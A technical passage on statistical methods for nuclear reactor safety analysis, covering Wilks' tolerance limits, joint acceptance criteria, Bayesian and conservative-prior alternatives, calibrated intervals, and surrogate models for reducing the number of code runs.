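Separate and joint tests can give different results once a plan allows exceedances. Suppose a team plans 93 runs and will accept one exceedance. One run exceeds the temperature limit and a different run exceeds the local oxidation limit. Tested separately, each criterion has only one exceedance and passes at 95/95. But two of the 93 runs have failed, which gives only 85% confidence that at least 95% of possible runs would meet both limits. Pál and Makai's warning about separate tests applies here, because the separate tests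 would pass a plant that hasn't been shown to comply with the rule as a whole at 95/95.

By 2013 they had also listed drawbacks of the sign test. Because the number of failures is a whole number, the true confidence jumps erratically as the unknown probability changes and can be much higher than the stated 95%. They judged the Clopper-Pearson interval too conservative for practical use unless the stated confidence must hold in every case. Safety regulators normally want that guarantee, so the drawback matters less in licensing than in an opinion poll.

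Sometimes no single run produces all the outputs. For example, one group may calculate temperature with one code while another calculates oxidation with a different code and its own random inputs. The sign test can't be used then, because nobody can tell whether a given accident would meet all the limits.

Mendizábal Sanz proves that a team can still make a joint 95/95 statement by testing each criterion at a stricter level. If each of three limits covers 98.33% of outcomes, at most 5% fall outside one or more of them. The risks of error add up in the same way, so each limit also needs 98.33% confidence. Wilks' formula then gives 244 runs for each criterion, or 732 in all if each has its own set of runs. Each criterion needs 146 runs if there are two criteria and 1,058 if there are ten.

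The allowances need not be equal. If the temperature code is slow and the oxidation calculations are fast, the team can give temperature 4 of the 5 percentage points and each oxidation limit half a point. Temperature then needs only 79 runs, while the oxidation limits need 1,058 each.

Mendizábal Sanz also gives a slightly weaker requirement for independent criteria, 239 runs each instead of 244. It multiplies the three coverages and the three confidences instead of adding up the errors. Drawing separate random inputs for each calculation makes the confidences independent, but temperature and oxidation in a real accident remain physically linked. Multiplying the coverages is still safe if high values tend to occur together, as the physics suggests, but it would be wrong if accidents that were mild in one respect tended to be severe in another. The assumption hardly seems worth defending to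 save five runs in 244.

### Turning three outputs into one

The sign test gives a pass or fail result but no margin. Mendizábal Sanz describes a change of variable that provides a margin and still needs only 59 runs. Before sampling, the team chooses a reference value for each output. It then divides each output of a run by its reference value and keeps only the largest ratio, W. Wilks' method applies to W as it would to a single output such as a temperature.

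The regulatory limits are natural reference values. For run A, the ratios are 1104/1204, 6.2/17 and 0.33/1, or 0.917, 0.365 and 0.33, so W is 0.917. No other run has a higher W. The team can state with 95% confidence that in at least 95% of outcomes every output is below 91.7% of its limit. A run meets all the limits when its W is below 1, so this analysis passes exactly when the sign test does, but it also shows how far the outputs are below their limits.

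This method avoids the extra runs of Wald's procedure because the data determine only one number, so the three limits move in and out together rather than separately as in Wald's.

The drawback is that some of the limits may be very loose. In the example, temperature sets W, and the joint limits are 1104 °C, 15.6% and 0.92%. No run had a local oxidation above 6.2%, so the limit of 15.6% gives almost no information about oxidation. The oxidation limit even depends on the temperature scale. With temperatures in kelvin, the largest ratio is 0.932 and the oxidation limit rises to 15.8%.

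Other reference values can give worse results. Suppose one extra run with nominal inputs gives a temperature of 930 °C, local oxidation of 3% and core-wide oxidation of 0.2%, and the team uses these as its reference values. Run A's local oxidation is 2.07 times the nominal value, which is now the largest ratio in the sample. The joint limits become 6.2% for local oxidation, 0.41% for core-wide oxidation and 1922 °C for temperature, although the hottest run reached only 1104 °C. The analysis would fail the temperature criterion because oxidation varies proportionally much more than temperature.

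Mendizábal Sanz therefore recommends reference values that give the ratios similar ranges. Even then, he expects Wald's procedure to produce tighter regions in general. The change of variable is most useful when there are very many outputs. A code calculates temperature at thousands of moments during an accident, and each moment can count as a separate output. Wald's procedure would need more runs for each one. The change of variable gives a band around the whole temperature curve from 59 runs, though the band may be too wide to be of much use.

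### The number of runs in licensed methods

Westinghouse's ASTRUM method uses 124 runs, the number from Wald's procedure for three outputs, while AREVA's method used 59. The NRC accepted both counts within about a year of each other, for plants subject to the same rule.

The rule's wording allows both. There is also a practical argument for 59 runs. Westinghouse's *Sequential embedding statistical analysis for multidimensional tolerance limits*, a patent based on a 2017 application, acknowledges that temperature is usually the output closest to its limit. If the temperature passes, oxidation usually passes too. If all 59 runs meet all three limits, the sign test justifies a joint claim, however the outputs are correlated.

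A 124-run analysis lets the applicant state three figures jointly at 95/95, but it makes passing harder, because all 124 runs must succeed if their largest values are compared with the regulatory limits. A design that breaks at least one limit in 1% of outcomes has a 55% chance of getting through 59 runs without a failure, but only a 29% chance of getting through 124. A sign test planned in advance for the same 124 runs would allow two failures, and the design would pass 87% of the time.

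An applicant who only has to show compliance therefore uses more computing time than necessary by comparing the maxima of 124 runs with the limits. The joint region is worth computing if the applicant needs the three values themselves, for instance to check them against criteria that may change later.

Westinghouse patented a version of Wald's procedure that addresses the limits' dependence on the order of the outputs and can also make the limits less extreme. Wald's procedure gives each output one turn. The patented version uses more runs and gives some or all of the outputs several turns. At each turn, the team takes the output's most extreme value among the remaining runs as its new limit, replacing any earlier one, and removes the run that set it. The confidence depends only on the number of runs and the total number of turns.

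To treat three outputs alike, the team can give each one three turns in rotation. These nine turns take 286 runs at 95/95. To get a tighter temperature limit, it can give each oxidation output one turn and then temperature four. These six turns take 208 runs, and the temperature limit becomes the fourth-highest value left after the oxidation turns. For a loss-of-coolant analysis, Westinghouse advises giving temperature the most turns and putting them last. The team has to fix the number of runs and the sequence of turns before it processes any results.

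## Bayesian versions of the limit

Under the methods described so far, the team needs 59 runs even if the same plant or a similar one passed an earlier analysis. A Bayesian analysis can use that earlier evidence. Before making any runs, the analyst assigns a probability distribution, called the prior, to the unknown exceedance probability, then updates it with the results to get the posterior distribution. Thomas Bayes worked out the case in which every value of the unknown probability is equally likely at the start in an essay published in 1763, long before Wilks' theorem.

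### Earlier evidence as extra runs

Call the exceedance probability p. It is a fixed number that nobody knows, and the prior describes how plausible each value is to the analyst. A convenient choice is a beta(d, e) distribution, from the family that describes coverage in Wilks' theorem, with a density proportional to p^(d−1) × (1 − p)^(e−1). The probability of seeing E exceedances in N runs is proportional to p^E × (1 − p)^(N−E). By Bayes' theorem the posterior is proportional to the product of these two expressions, so the exponents add:

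beta(d, e) becomes beta(d + E, e + N − E)

The update therefore requires only counting. Mendizábal Sanz interprets the prior as d exceedances in d + e earlier runs, even when d and e are not whole numbers. The upper credible limit is the value that p lies below with 95% posterior probability. If this limit is under 5%, the plant meets the Bayesian counterpart of the 95/95 standard.

A uniform prior, which treats all values of p between 0 and 1 alike, is beta(1, 1). After N runs without an exceedance the posterior is beta(1, N + 1), and

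Pr(p < 0.05) = 1 − 0.95^(N+1)

This reaches 95% at 58 runs, one fewer than Wilks' formula requires.

### Two meanings of 95%

The two answers are nearly the same, but they describe different things. Suppose 5,900 plants have exceedance probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1, as the uniform prior assumes, and each makes 58 runs. About 100 plants will have no exceedances, and about 95 of those will have a true exceedance probability below 5%. The Bayesian 95% is this share of the plants that pass. Unlike the confidence level in Wilks' method, it is a probability about the particular plant under review, and its accuracy depends on the assumed spread of exceedance probabilities.

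Wilks' confidence level needs no assumption about other plants. Any plant with a true exceedance probability of 5% or more has less than a 5% chance of passing 59 runs. But the confidence level does not give the share of passing plants whose exceedance probability is below 5%. If every applicant had an exceedance probability of 6%, each would have a 2.6% chance of passing, so the guarantee would hold, yet every plant that passed would have an exceedance probability above 5%.

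Depending on the prior, a rule's posterior probability and its frequentist confidence can differ widely. In the table below, the third column gives the number of runs, N, that a plant needs for 95% posterior probability if none exceeds the criterion. The last column gives the frequentist confidence of the same rule, 1 − 0.95^N.

| Prior | Equivalent earlier evidence | Runs needed | Frequentist confidence |
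|---|---|---|---|
| beta(2, 1) | 2 exceedances in 3 runs | 91 | 99.1% |
| beta(1, 0) | 1 exceedance in 1 run | 59 | 95.15% |
| beta(1, 1), uniform | 1 exceedance in 2 runs | 58 | 94.9% |
| beta(½, ½), Jeffreys | half an exceedance in 1 run | 38 | 85.8% |
| beta(1, 30) | 1 exceedance in 31 runs | 29 | 77.4% |

The beta(1, 0) prior reproduces Wilks' number exactly. It is improper, meaning that it isn't a real probability distribution, because its density rises so steeply near p = 1 that the total is infinite. One run without an exceedance turns it into the uniform prior, which is why the uniform prior needs one run fewer. With a beta(1, 0) prior, the upper credible limit equals the Clopper-Pearson bound for any number of exceedances, so the prior also gives 93 runs with one exceedance and 124 with two. Using the Clopper-Pearson bound is therefore like starting with a single earlier run that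 exceeded the criterion. Mendizábal Sanz takes the equivalence between the prior and the bound as a hint of how conservative the Clopper-Pearson method is.

Statisticians use both the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior when they have no information about p. Both have a mean of 50%, but the uniform prior requires 58 runs and the Jeffreys prior only 38. The Jeffreys prior requires fewer because it puts 14% of its probability below p = 0.05, compared with 5% for the uniform prior. A plant with an exceedance probability just over 5% has a 14% chance of passing 38 runs, nearly three times what the 95/95 standard allows. Since having no information about p doesn't determine which prior to use, a regulator who accepts a Bayesian limit has to specify the prior as well as the two percentages.

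Pál and Makai correctly derived the formula above from the uniform prior in 2002, but 10 of the 27 run numbers in their printed table are wrong. For 95/95 with no exceedance they give 57 runs, which yields only 94.9% confidence. The recomputed values are below, with the printed figure in brackets where it differs.

| Posterior probability | Coverage | No exceedance | One exceedance | Two exceedances |
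|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 21 | 37 (31) | 51 |
| 90% | 95% | 44 | 76 (75) | 104 |
| 90% | 99% | 229 (228) | 387 | 530 |
| 95% | 90% | 28 (27) | 45 | 60 |
| 95% | 95% | 58 (57) | 92 | 123 |
| 95% | 99% | 298 (297) | 472 | 627 (626) |
| 99% | 90% | 43 | 63 | 80 |
| 99% | 95% | 89 | 129 | 164 |
| 99% | 99% | 458 (457) | 661 (660) | 837 (836) |

All ten incorrect entries are too low, nine of them by one run. Each correct entry is one less than the number Wilks' formula gives for the corresponding order.

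### Priors from similar plants

The main attraction of a Bayesian approach is that it can use an informed prior; saving one run in 59 is not enough to justify it. Reliability engineers routinely start from databases of failures in similar equipment and combine them with data from the system they are studying, a practice Mendizábal Sanz describes as widely accepted. An accident analyst could likewise base a prior on earlier calculations.

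Suppose that an earlier analysis of a similar plant made 60 runs without an exceedance. The plants differ somewhat, so the team counts each old run as half a run. Starting from beta(1, 0), this gives the beta(1, 30) prior in the table, and 29 new runs are enough. If the team counted the old runs in full, the new plant would pass with no new runs. The number of new runs needed therefore depends on the discount, which the team can't determine from the data.

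Sometimes the analyst has only a rough estimate of the exceedance probability, say 2%, and chooses a beta prior with that mean. The number of runs required still depends on which beta prior is chosen. Beta(½, 24.5) and beta(2, 98) both have a mean of 2%, but the first requires 14 runs without an exceedance, while the second requires none because it already puts 96% of its probability below p = 0.05.

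An analyst can also place the prior on the temperatures themselves and combine it with the distribution from the code runs. Mendizábal Sanz suggests that the information for this prior could come from analyses of the same or a similar accident, or from tests in experimental facilities. Regulators could also use a sceptical prior to increase the number of runs required. A beta(2, 1) prior, for example, raises it to 91.

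He has reservations about using informed priors in licensing. In his view, the earlier analysis should concern the same or a very similar plant design, with the same operating conditions and accident scenario, because otherwise it could distort the result. He accepts a distortion only if it makes the result more conservative, and he warns that the effort of justifying the prior could outweigh any gain in margin.

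Computing time supports his view, at least for faster codes. The cluster on which Lee and colleagues made their 3,500 runs could complete the 30 runs saved by the beta(1, 30) prior in about three hours. Arguing with a regulator about how closely two plants resemble each other would take much longer. The prior becomes more worthwhile when a code needs days per run, or when a plant's new analysis differs from its previous one only by a small correction.

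Nuclear engineers face a similar choice when they check that used fuel in storage can't start a chain reaction. They must turn the differences between their codes' results and experiments into a safety allowance. In *Case Study on the Performance of Bayesian and Frequentist Statistical Approaches*, Vasiliev, Frankl and colleagues (2025) compared frequentist tolerance limits with a Bayesian approach to setting this allowance.

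### The least favourable prior

An analyst who can defend only part of a prior can use conservative Bayesian inference, which starts from that part. Researchers developed it for safety-critical software, such as the programs that shut down a reactor, where testers hope to see no failures. Peter Bishop, Robin Bloomfield, Bev Littlewood and colleagues published an early version in 2011, and Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others extended it.

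*Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives a typical example of a partial belief, that the assessor is 90% confident the probability of a catastrophic failure is below 0.001. Infinitely many priors are consistent with this belief. The assessor considers all of them and reports the posterior from the prior that is worst for the claim.

Here is how this works for a reactor analysis. Suppose the analyst is 90% sure that p is at most 1%, will say nothing more, and wants to show that p is below 5%. Clean runs favour small values of p, so the least favourable prior puts the whole 90% at the largest value allowed, exactly 1%. It puts the other 10% just above 5%, where the claim is false but a bad plant is hardest to expose. After N runs without an exceedance, the probability that p is below 5% is at least

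0.9 × 0.99^N / (0.9 × 0.99^N + 0.1 × 0.95^N)

The posterior probability is 94.98% after 18 runs and 95.2% after 19, so 19 runs are enough. If the analyst is only 50% sure that p is at most 1%, the number rises to 72, more than the 59 runs Wilks' method needs with no prior belief.

The gap between the threshold in the belief and the threshold in the claim matters even more. If the analyst is 90% sure that p is at most 4%, instead of 1%, the claim takes 72 runs. It takes 711 if the belief is about 4.9%. If the belief is about 5% itself, no number of runs is enough. The least favourable prior then puts 90% of the probability at 5% and 10% just above it, and clean runs don't distinguish these two values, so the analyst remains 90% sure.

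A single exceedance reduces the guaranteed probability of the claim to zero, and it stays there however many clean runs follow. The least favourable prior in this case puts the 90% prior probability at p = 0, which agrees with the stated belief. The exceedance rules that value out, so only the 10% above p = 5% is left.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, argue that it is a mistake to dismiss an unfavourable conclusion as too conservative if the assessor's beliefs and data do not exclude it. To avoid the collapse to zero, the assessor needs evidence that the software is very reliable but not perfect, which means stating how much probability lies near zero and how much lies a little higher.

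They also measured what it costs to leave a prior incomplete. In their example, an assessor wants 99% probability that a program will handle its next 46 demands without failure. With a uniform prior this takes 4,602 failure-free demands. They then kept only three facts from the uniform prior:

- a one-in-a-million chance that the failure probability is at most 0.000001
- a 99-in-a-million chance that it lies between that value and 0.0001
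- the remaining 99.99% above 0.0001

The least favourable prior that agrees with these facts requires 46,861 demands, about ten times as many.

The uniform prior satisfies the same three facts, so the extra demands come entirely from no longer assuming its shape. The least favourable prior puts the remaining 99.99% of its probability at a failure probability of about 0.00024. A program that bad has a fair chance of completing several thousand test demands without a failure, but it has a 1.1% chance of failing at least once in the next 46. If the test produces one failure, the totals rise to 9,229 demands for the uniform prior and 52,320 for the conservative one. If the assessor had set the upper boundary above about 0.00022 instead of at 0.0001, no number of demands could support the claim after one failure.

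Salako and Muhammad point out that the most conservative prior depends on the claim and the data, so a prior that is conservative for one claim may be optimistic for another. A conservative prior also does not correct a wrong model of the data. The calculation assumes that demands succeed or fail independently, and Salako and Muhammad cite work showing that small departures from independence can change the result considerably.

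Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a safety monitor that can fail either by raising a false alarm or by missing a danger. If the log records that the monitor failed but not how, the assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data conservatively.

### Calibrating a posterior to behave like Wilks' limit

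Counting exceedances discards the temperatures. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals*, from March 2026, uses them and puts the posterior directly on the 95% quantile. An ordinary Bayesian analysis would need a formula for the probability of each temperature, which means assuming a distribution shape. The paper replaces that formula with a penalty on each candidate quantile. Each run above the candidate adds 0.95 per degree of distance, and each run below it adds 0.05. The total penalty is smallest at the sample's 95% quantile.

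The posterior density is proportional to exp(−η × total penalty), with a flat prior unless the analyst has real information about the quantile. The number η, called the learning rate, controls the width. A small η spreads the posterior out and raises the upper limit, while a large η narrows the posterior and lowers the limit. With an arbitrary η the stated confidence would mean nothing, so the analyst has to calibrate it:

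1. Draw about 200 new samples from the original runs, with replacement, so that some runs appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Calculate the upper limit from each new sample with the current η.
3. Count how often the limit reaches the 95% quantile of the original sample.
4. Lower η if this happens too rarely, raise it if it happens too often, and repeat 10 to 20 times.

The analyst tunes the posterior, without further code runs, until its limits succeed in the required share of repeated samples. This makes the confidence level frequentist again, although the calculation is Bayesian.

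The paper compares these limits with Wilks' in 1,000 simulated samples from each of four distributions. At 95% coverage and 90% confidence, Wilks' method needs 45 values, and both methods used 45. The average upper limits were as follows (the true quantiles are exact or calculated from the stated distributions).

| Distribution | True 95% quantile | Calibrated limit | Wilks' limit |
|---|---|---|---|
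| Normal | 1.64 | 2.03 | 2.21 |
| Gamma, moderately skewed | 4.74 | 5.78 | 6.35 |
| Pareto, long upper tail | 4.47 | 7.21 | 12.89 |
| Normal with 10% extreme values | 2.32 | 6.75 | 11.83 |

The calibrated limits reached the true quantile in 89% to 91% of samples, as intended. For the normal distribution, they were only slightly lower than Wilks' limits. For the Pareto distribution, the average excess over the true quantile fell by about two-thirds, because the calibrated limit does not depend on a single extreme value. At 90% coverage, the method also gave close to 90% confidence with as few as 15 values, whereas Wilks' method needs 22.

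The calibration step is essential. Two other Bayesian methods in the comparison assumed a distribution for the data and did not include this step. The limit from one of them reached the true 95% quantile of the gamma distribution in only 37% of samples.

A reactor regulator would have several reasons to hesitate. The simulations used 90% confidence throughout, so they do not test the 95/95 case. The theoretical guarantee is also asymptotic, so the confidence approaches its stated value as the sample grows, whereas Wilks' formula is exact for 59 runs. With 59 runs, the calibration uses the sample's 95% quantile in place of the true one, and resampling cannot produce a temperature higher than the highest in the original runs.

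The results are also sensitive to the tuning. In a separate test with 22 values from the Pareto distribution, well-chosen settings gave the intended 90% confidence, but two other settings gave 74% and 71%. The settings that worked for the normal distribution started from a different η than those for the Pareto. An analyst with a few dozen temperatures doesn't know which distribution they follow, and would have to choose the settings using trial calibrations or an estimate of the density near the quantile.

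On a real set of 15 measurements of lead in air, the standard calibration failed, with η drifting towards zero. A search over many values of η then gave an upper limit of 436 micrograms per cubic metre for 75% coverage and 85% confidence. Wilks' method gave 1,000. The true quantile is unknown, though the calibrated limit may well be closer to it.

In an example from drug manufacturing, the definition of the interval determined whether it met the specification. The potency of each batch had to lie between 90% and 110% of a reference value. There were 25 measurements, far fewer than the 93 that Wilks' method needs for a two-sided 95/95 interval. One calibrated interval, designed to contain 95% of batches in total, ran from 91.3% to 109.2% and met the specification. Another, designed to enclose the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles separately, ran from 88.9% to 112.0% and did not. The manufacturer would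 have to choose the definition before seeing the measurements, as with the order of a Wilks limit.

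## Surrogate models and other ways to use fewer code runs

The limit from 59 runs is the highest temperature, and it would be the same if the other 58 were all 100 degrees cooler. Wilks' rule uses only the ranks of the results, not the distances between them or the inputs that produced them. An analyst who also uses the distances or inputs can often get a lower limit from the same runs, or a similar limit from fewer. But the analyst then has to assume something about the distribution or the code, and the limit may be too low if the assumption is wrong.

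### Assuming a normal distribution

If the outcomes follow a normal distribution, the upper tolerance limit is

mean + k × standard deviation

where the analyst calculates the mean and standard deviation from the runs. The factor k allows for the error in both estimates. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* gives it as t/√N, where N is the number of runs. For a 95/95 limit, t is the 95% quantile of a non-central t distribution with N − 1 degrees of freedom and non-centrality parameter 1.645√N. This gives k = 2.91 for 10 runs, 2.40 for 20, 2.22 for 30 and 2.03 for 59. As N grows, k falls towards 1.645, the position of the true quantile.

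When outcomes are normally distributed, a 95/95 limit calculated from about 23 runs by assuming normality is on average as low as the largest of 59 runs. The assumption therefore saves about 36 runs, but the analyst can barely check it in the upper tail, where it matters, because only about one of the 23 runs is expected to lie above the 95% quantile.

*Sampling strategy and statistical analysis for radioactive waste characterization* describes how French engineers faced this problem when they measured the hydrogen released by 38 drums of radioactive waste. The mean was 2.18 litres a year and the standard deviation 2.67, so the distribution was strongly skewed. A fitted lognormal distribution put the 95% quantile at 8.5 litres. The normal formula would give a 95/95 limit of about 7.9 litres, below the lognormal estimate of the quantile it is supposed to bound. A statistical test rejected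 the lognormal distribution too, and the engineers expected trouble justifying the figure to safety authorities. They used a second-order Wilks limit instead, at 90% coverage and 90% confidence.

### Interpolation and the bootstrap

Interpolating between order statistics needs a weaker assumption. The highest of 80 outputs bounds the 95th percentile with 98.3% confidence and the second highest with 91.4%, so neither gives exactly 95%. In 1993 the statisticians Rudolf Beran and Peter Hall proposed interpolating linearly between neighbouring order statistics, which in this case puts the 95/95 limit 48% of the way down from the highest output to the second highest. Alan Hutson developed a related method in 1999, using order statistics of fractional rank.

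The confidence of an interpolated limit is no longer exact, because it depends on how the outcomes are spread between the two values. If the upper tail is exponential, the interpolated limit from 80 runs has about 97% confidence. If many outcomes are bunched just above the quantile, the confidence can fall almost to 91.4%. Interpolation can't reduce the minimum of 59 runs, because a team with fewer runs would have to extrapolate above its highest result.

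The bootstrap treats the sample as if it were the whole population. The analyst draws new samples of the same size from the original runs, with replacement, and calculates the 95% quantile of each. The limit is the value that 95% of these quantiles do not exceed.

With 59 runs, the sample's 95% quantile is its third-highest value. The hottest run appears three or more times in about 8% of the new samples, and in those it is the third-highest value. Because 8% is more than 5%, the bootstrap's 95% confidence limit is the hottest run, as in Wilks' method. With 30 runs the limit is also the hottest run, but its true confidence is 79% instead of 95%. With 70 runs it is the second hottest, which has 87% confidence. The bootstrap is more reliable with several hundred runs, when many of them lie above the quantile.

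### Letting a rough model choose the runs

If analysts have a fast model that roughly predicts which inputs will give high temperatures, they can use more of their code runs on those inputs and correct for the imbalance afterwards. Cannamela, Garnier and Iooss tested two ways of doing this in *Controlled stratification for quantile estimation* (2008).

In stratified sampling, analysts draw a large number of inputs, use the surrogate model to predict a temperature for each, and group the inputs by predicted temperature. One possible scheme divides the groups at the 50%, 90% and 95% quantiles of the predictions and makes a quarter of the code runs in each group. Half the runs then come from the hottest tenth of predictions. Analysts correct for this by weighting each group's results by its actual share of the input distribution. In importance sampling, they draw inputs from altered distributions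 that make high temperatures more likely and weight each run by the ratio of its original probability density to the altered one.

Both methods take every result from the real code, so a poor surrogate wastes runs but does not in itself bias the answer. If the surrogate had no predictive value, the scheme above would increase the variance of the estimated coverage by about two-thirds.

The test case was a large-break accident with 53 uncertain inputs. Each run of the French code CATHARE took 20 minutes. The surrogate model was a linear formula fitted to 30 runs, and it explained only 9% of the variance in the temperatures.

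| Method | Code runs | Estimated 95% quantile | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | 1,000 | 928 °C | 6 °C |
| Simple random sample | 200 | 926 °C | 12 °C |
| Stratified sampling, two tests | 30 + 200 each | 928 and 929 °C | 7 and 10 °C |
| Importance sampling, two tests | 30 + 200 each | 929 and 924 °C | 10 and 8 °C |

Cannamela and colleagues judged the guided methods nearly as precise as 1,000 random runs. The gain is smaller when the estimates are converted to upper limits. Adding 1.645 standard deviations to each estimate gives rough 95% upper limits of 937 to 945 °C for the guided methods, compared with 946 °C for 200 random runs.

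A first-order Wilks limit needs only 59 runs, but judging from the scatter in the table, it would be about 50 to 70 °C above the quantile on average. Most of the improvement therefore comes from making 200 runs instead of 59, not from the guided sampling.

### From response surfaces to neural networks

A fast model can also replace the code in the uncertainty calculation, as response surfaces did in the first US method. A response surface is usually a polynomial. A full quadratic in seven inputs has 36 coefficients, and fitting it takes at least that many runs. It would have 1,128 coefficients with the 46 inputs that Yu and colleagues varied. The first US method needed experts to shorten the list of inputs because the number of coefficients grows so quickly. Ahn, Chung and Lee present regression and Wilks' formula as the two established ways of dealing with a slow code.

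Polynomial chaos, a later refinement, represents the output as a weighted sum of polynomials chosen to suit the input distributions. *U&S analyses in a BWR NPP LB-Loca transient with ATF* applies both polynomial chaos and Wilks' method to a large pipe break in a boiling-water reactor with iron-chromium-aluminium cladding.

A Gaussian process treats the temperatures at all possible inputs as jointly normal random variables, with a correlation that weakens as the inputs move apart. The analyst doesn't have to choose a polynomial. Once fitted to the completed runs, the process gives a normal distribution for the temperature at any new input. The mean is the prediction, and the standard deviation measures its uncertainty, which is small near completed runs and grows with distance from them. Fynan and Ahn (2016) used a Gaussian process to study safety margins in a large-break accident.

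A neural network can represent more complicated relationships, but the usual kind gives a prediction without an error estimate. *Using Machine Learning to Predict the Fuel Peak Cladding Temperature* trained one for a large-break accident, and the network explained about 90% of the variance in temperature from 9 to 11 inputs. The remaining 10% corresponds to a typical error of about a third of the temperatures' standard deviation. With the 62 °C standard deviation of the ten invented runs, that would be about 20 °C.

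### Building and checking a surrogate

Iooss and Marrel (2018), in *Advanced methodology for uncertainty propagation in computer experiments*, built a surrogate for a medium-sized pipe break in an electrically heated test facility in Japan. It has the full height of a reactor but only 1/48 of the volume. They treated 27 inputs as uncertain and worked in five steps:

1. They made 500 training runs with CATHARE, using a Latin hypercube design. A common rule of thumb asks for at least ten runs per input, or 270 here.
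2. They tested whether the temperature depended on each input and kept 11 of the 27.
3. They fitted a Gaussian process to the temperatures, adding the 11 inputs in order of influence. A second Gaussian process described the scatter caused by the 16 omitted inputs.
4. They checked the predictions against 600 further code runs that they had not used for fitting. The surrogate explained 90% of the variance in these held-out runs.
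5. They sampled the surrogate many times and read off the 95% quantile.

Several thousand surrogate predictions took a few seconds. Iooss and Marrel could also work out which inputs mattered most. Friction between steam and water in the horizontal part of the pipes leaving the core accounted for 59% of the variance.

A surrogate also lets analysts change the input distributions without running the code again. *Optimal Uncertainty Quantification of a risk measurement from a thermal-hydraulic code* (2019) used a Gaussian process built from 1,000 CATHARE runs to look for the highest quantile that any plausible set of input distributions could produce.

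### Why a million samples are not enough

Cannamela and colleagues also fitted a Gaussian process to 200 runs of their large-break accident and sampled it a million times. The sampling error was practically zero, but the estimated quantile was 917 °C, 11 degrees below the estimate from 1,000 code runs. A billion samples would have given the same answer, because extra samples make the estimate of the surrogate's quantile more precise but add no information about the code.

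The error tends to be in the dangerous direction, with the estimated quantile too low, because a surrogate smooths the code's results and its predictions vary less than the real temperatures. In the earlier normal example, the temperatures have a standard deviation of 62 °C. If a surrogate explains 90% of their variance, its predictions have a standard deviation of about 59 °C and a 95% quantile of 1030 °C, compared with the true 1035 °C.

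Overall accuracy is also a poor guide to accuracy near the quantile. A Gaussian process fitted to 100 runs explained 66% of the variance in the large-break temperatures, compared with 9% for the linear formula, but it identified the hottest 5% of outcomes less well than the formula did. The quantile calculated from the Gaussian process alone was 912 °C, and when Cannamela and colleagues used it to guide 200 stratified runs, they got 917 °C. The linear formula had led to 928 and 929 °C.

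### Carrying the surrogate's error into the limit

A Gaussian process can account for the surrogate's error. Analysts use it to generate many random versions of the whole temperature function, all consistent with the training runs, rather than relying only on its mean prediction. They then calculate the 95% quantile of each version. The spread of these quantiles shows how uncertain the surrogate is, and the upper limit is the value that 95% of them fall below.

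Iooss and Marrel compared this approach with simpler ones. The upper end of each 90% interval below serves as a one-sided 95% confidence limit.

| Method | Code runs | Estimated 95% quantile | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted code runs, used as the reference | 1,100 | 742.3 °C | not given |
| Sorted code runs with bootstrap | 500 | 746.8 °C | 736.7 to 747.4 °C |
| Surrogate, mean predictions only | 500 | about 736 °C | none |
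| Surrogate, constant scatter from omitted inputs | 500 | 747.1 °C | 742.9 to 751.3 °C |
| Surrogate, varying scatter from omitted inputs | 500 | 741.5 °C | 738.8 to 744.2 °C |

The estimate from the mean predictions alone was about 6 degrees too low. When Iooss and Marrel included the surrogate's error but assumed that the omitted inputs caused the same scatter everywhere, the whole interval lay above the reference. They got the closest estimate by letting the scatter vary. The reference isn't exact. It includes the 500 training runs, and its sampling error is probably a few degrees.

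The practical gain over Wilks' method is small here. For 500 random runs, his formula would use the 17th-highest temperature as the 95/95 limit. The bootstrap limit of 747.4 °C should be close to that value. The best surrogate lowers the limit by only about 3 degrees, to 744.2 °C, and requires several assumptions about the code. (A first-order limit from 59 runs would probably average some 25 degrees above the quantile.)

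Surrogate error sometimes hardly matters. *Uncertainty Quantification in Coupled Multiphysics Systems via Gaussian Process Surrogates* (2026) studied how fuel assemblies bend in a reactor core, and its surrogates added at most 0.26 mm of uncertainty to displacements of about 10 mm. In other cases, the surrogate error has to be combined with the variation in the inputs. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning-Based Prediction* (Du, 2025) uses polynomial chaos to propagate both to the result together.

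These methods rely on a statistical model of the surrogate's error, but Wilks' formula can bound the error without one. Analysts fix the surrogate, make new random code runs, and record how far each temperature exceeds the surrogate's prediction. With 119 new runs, they can be 95% confident that at least 97.5% of outcomes exceed the prediction by no more than the largest recorded excess. Adding that excess to the 97.5% quantile of the surrogate's predictions gives a valid 95/95 limit, because at most 2.5% of outcomes exceed each of the two bounds and so at most 5% exceed their sum.

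This guarantee takes twice as many runs as Wilks' original method, plus the training runs. For the normal example above, the combined limit would average about 1100 °C, while the largest of 59 runs averages 1076 °C. No matter how the team divides the 5% between the two parts, it needs more than 59 new runs. So a surrogate can reduce the number of runs below 59 only if the analyst assumes it is more accurate than the new runs can prove.

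### Placing new runs near the limit

A surrogate's accuracy matters most near the quantile or the acceptance criterion, but training runs spread evenly over the inputs mostly fall elsewhere. In an adaptive design, analysts fit a Gaussian process to a small first set of runs, then look for inputs where the predicted temperature is close to the quantile and still uncertain. They run the code there, refit the surrogate and repeat. *Sequential design of experiments for estimating percentiles of black-box functions* (Labopin-Richard, 2016) proposed two such methods. In one approach, stepwise uncertainty reduction, analysts choose the run expected to reduce the remaining uncertainty most.

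Adaptively chosen runs don't count toward the confidence level in Wilks' formula, which assumes that each run has a 5% chance of exceeding the true 95th percentile. If a team makes 30 random runs and 29 adaptive ones, the guaranteed confidence is 79%, based on the random runs alone. The largest result from all 59 runs is still a valid upper limit at that confidence, because the adaptive runs can only raise the maximum.

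Counting exceedances also fails. An adaptive search for the boundary of safe operation might place half its runs above the criterion, even if only 1% of random outcomes lie there. An analyst using the Clopper-Pearson formula would then reject a very good design.

Adaptive designs are also harder to organise, because the surrogate has to send new inputs to the code after each round. Marrel, Iooss and Chabridon (2020), in *The ICSCREAM methodology*, could not use one for a realistic French reactor model with about 100 uncertain inputs, because they wanted a tool that engineers could use without connecting it to the code. They relied instead on a single batch of about 1,000 runs made at the start.

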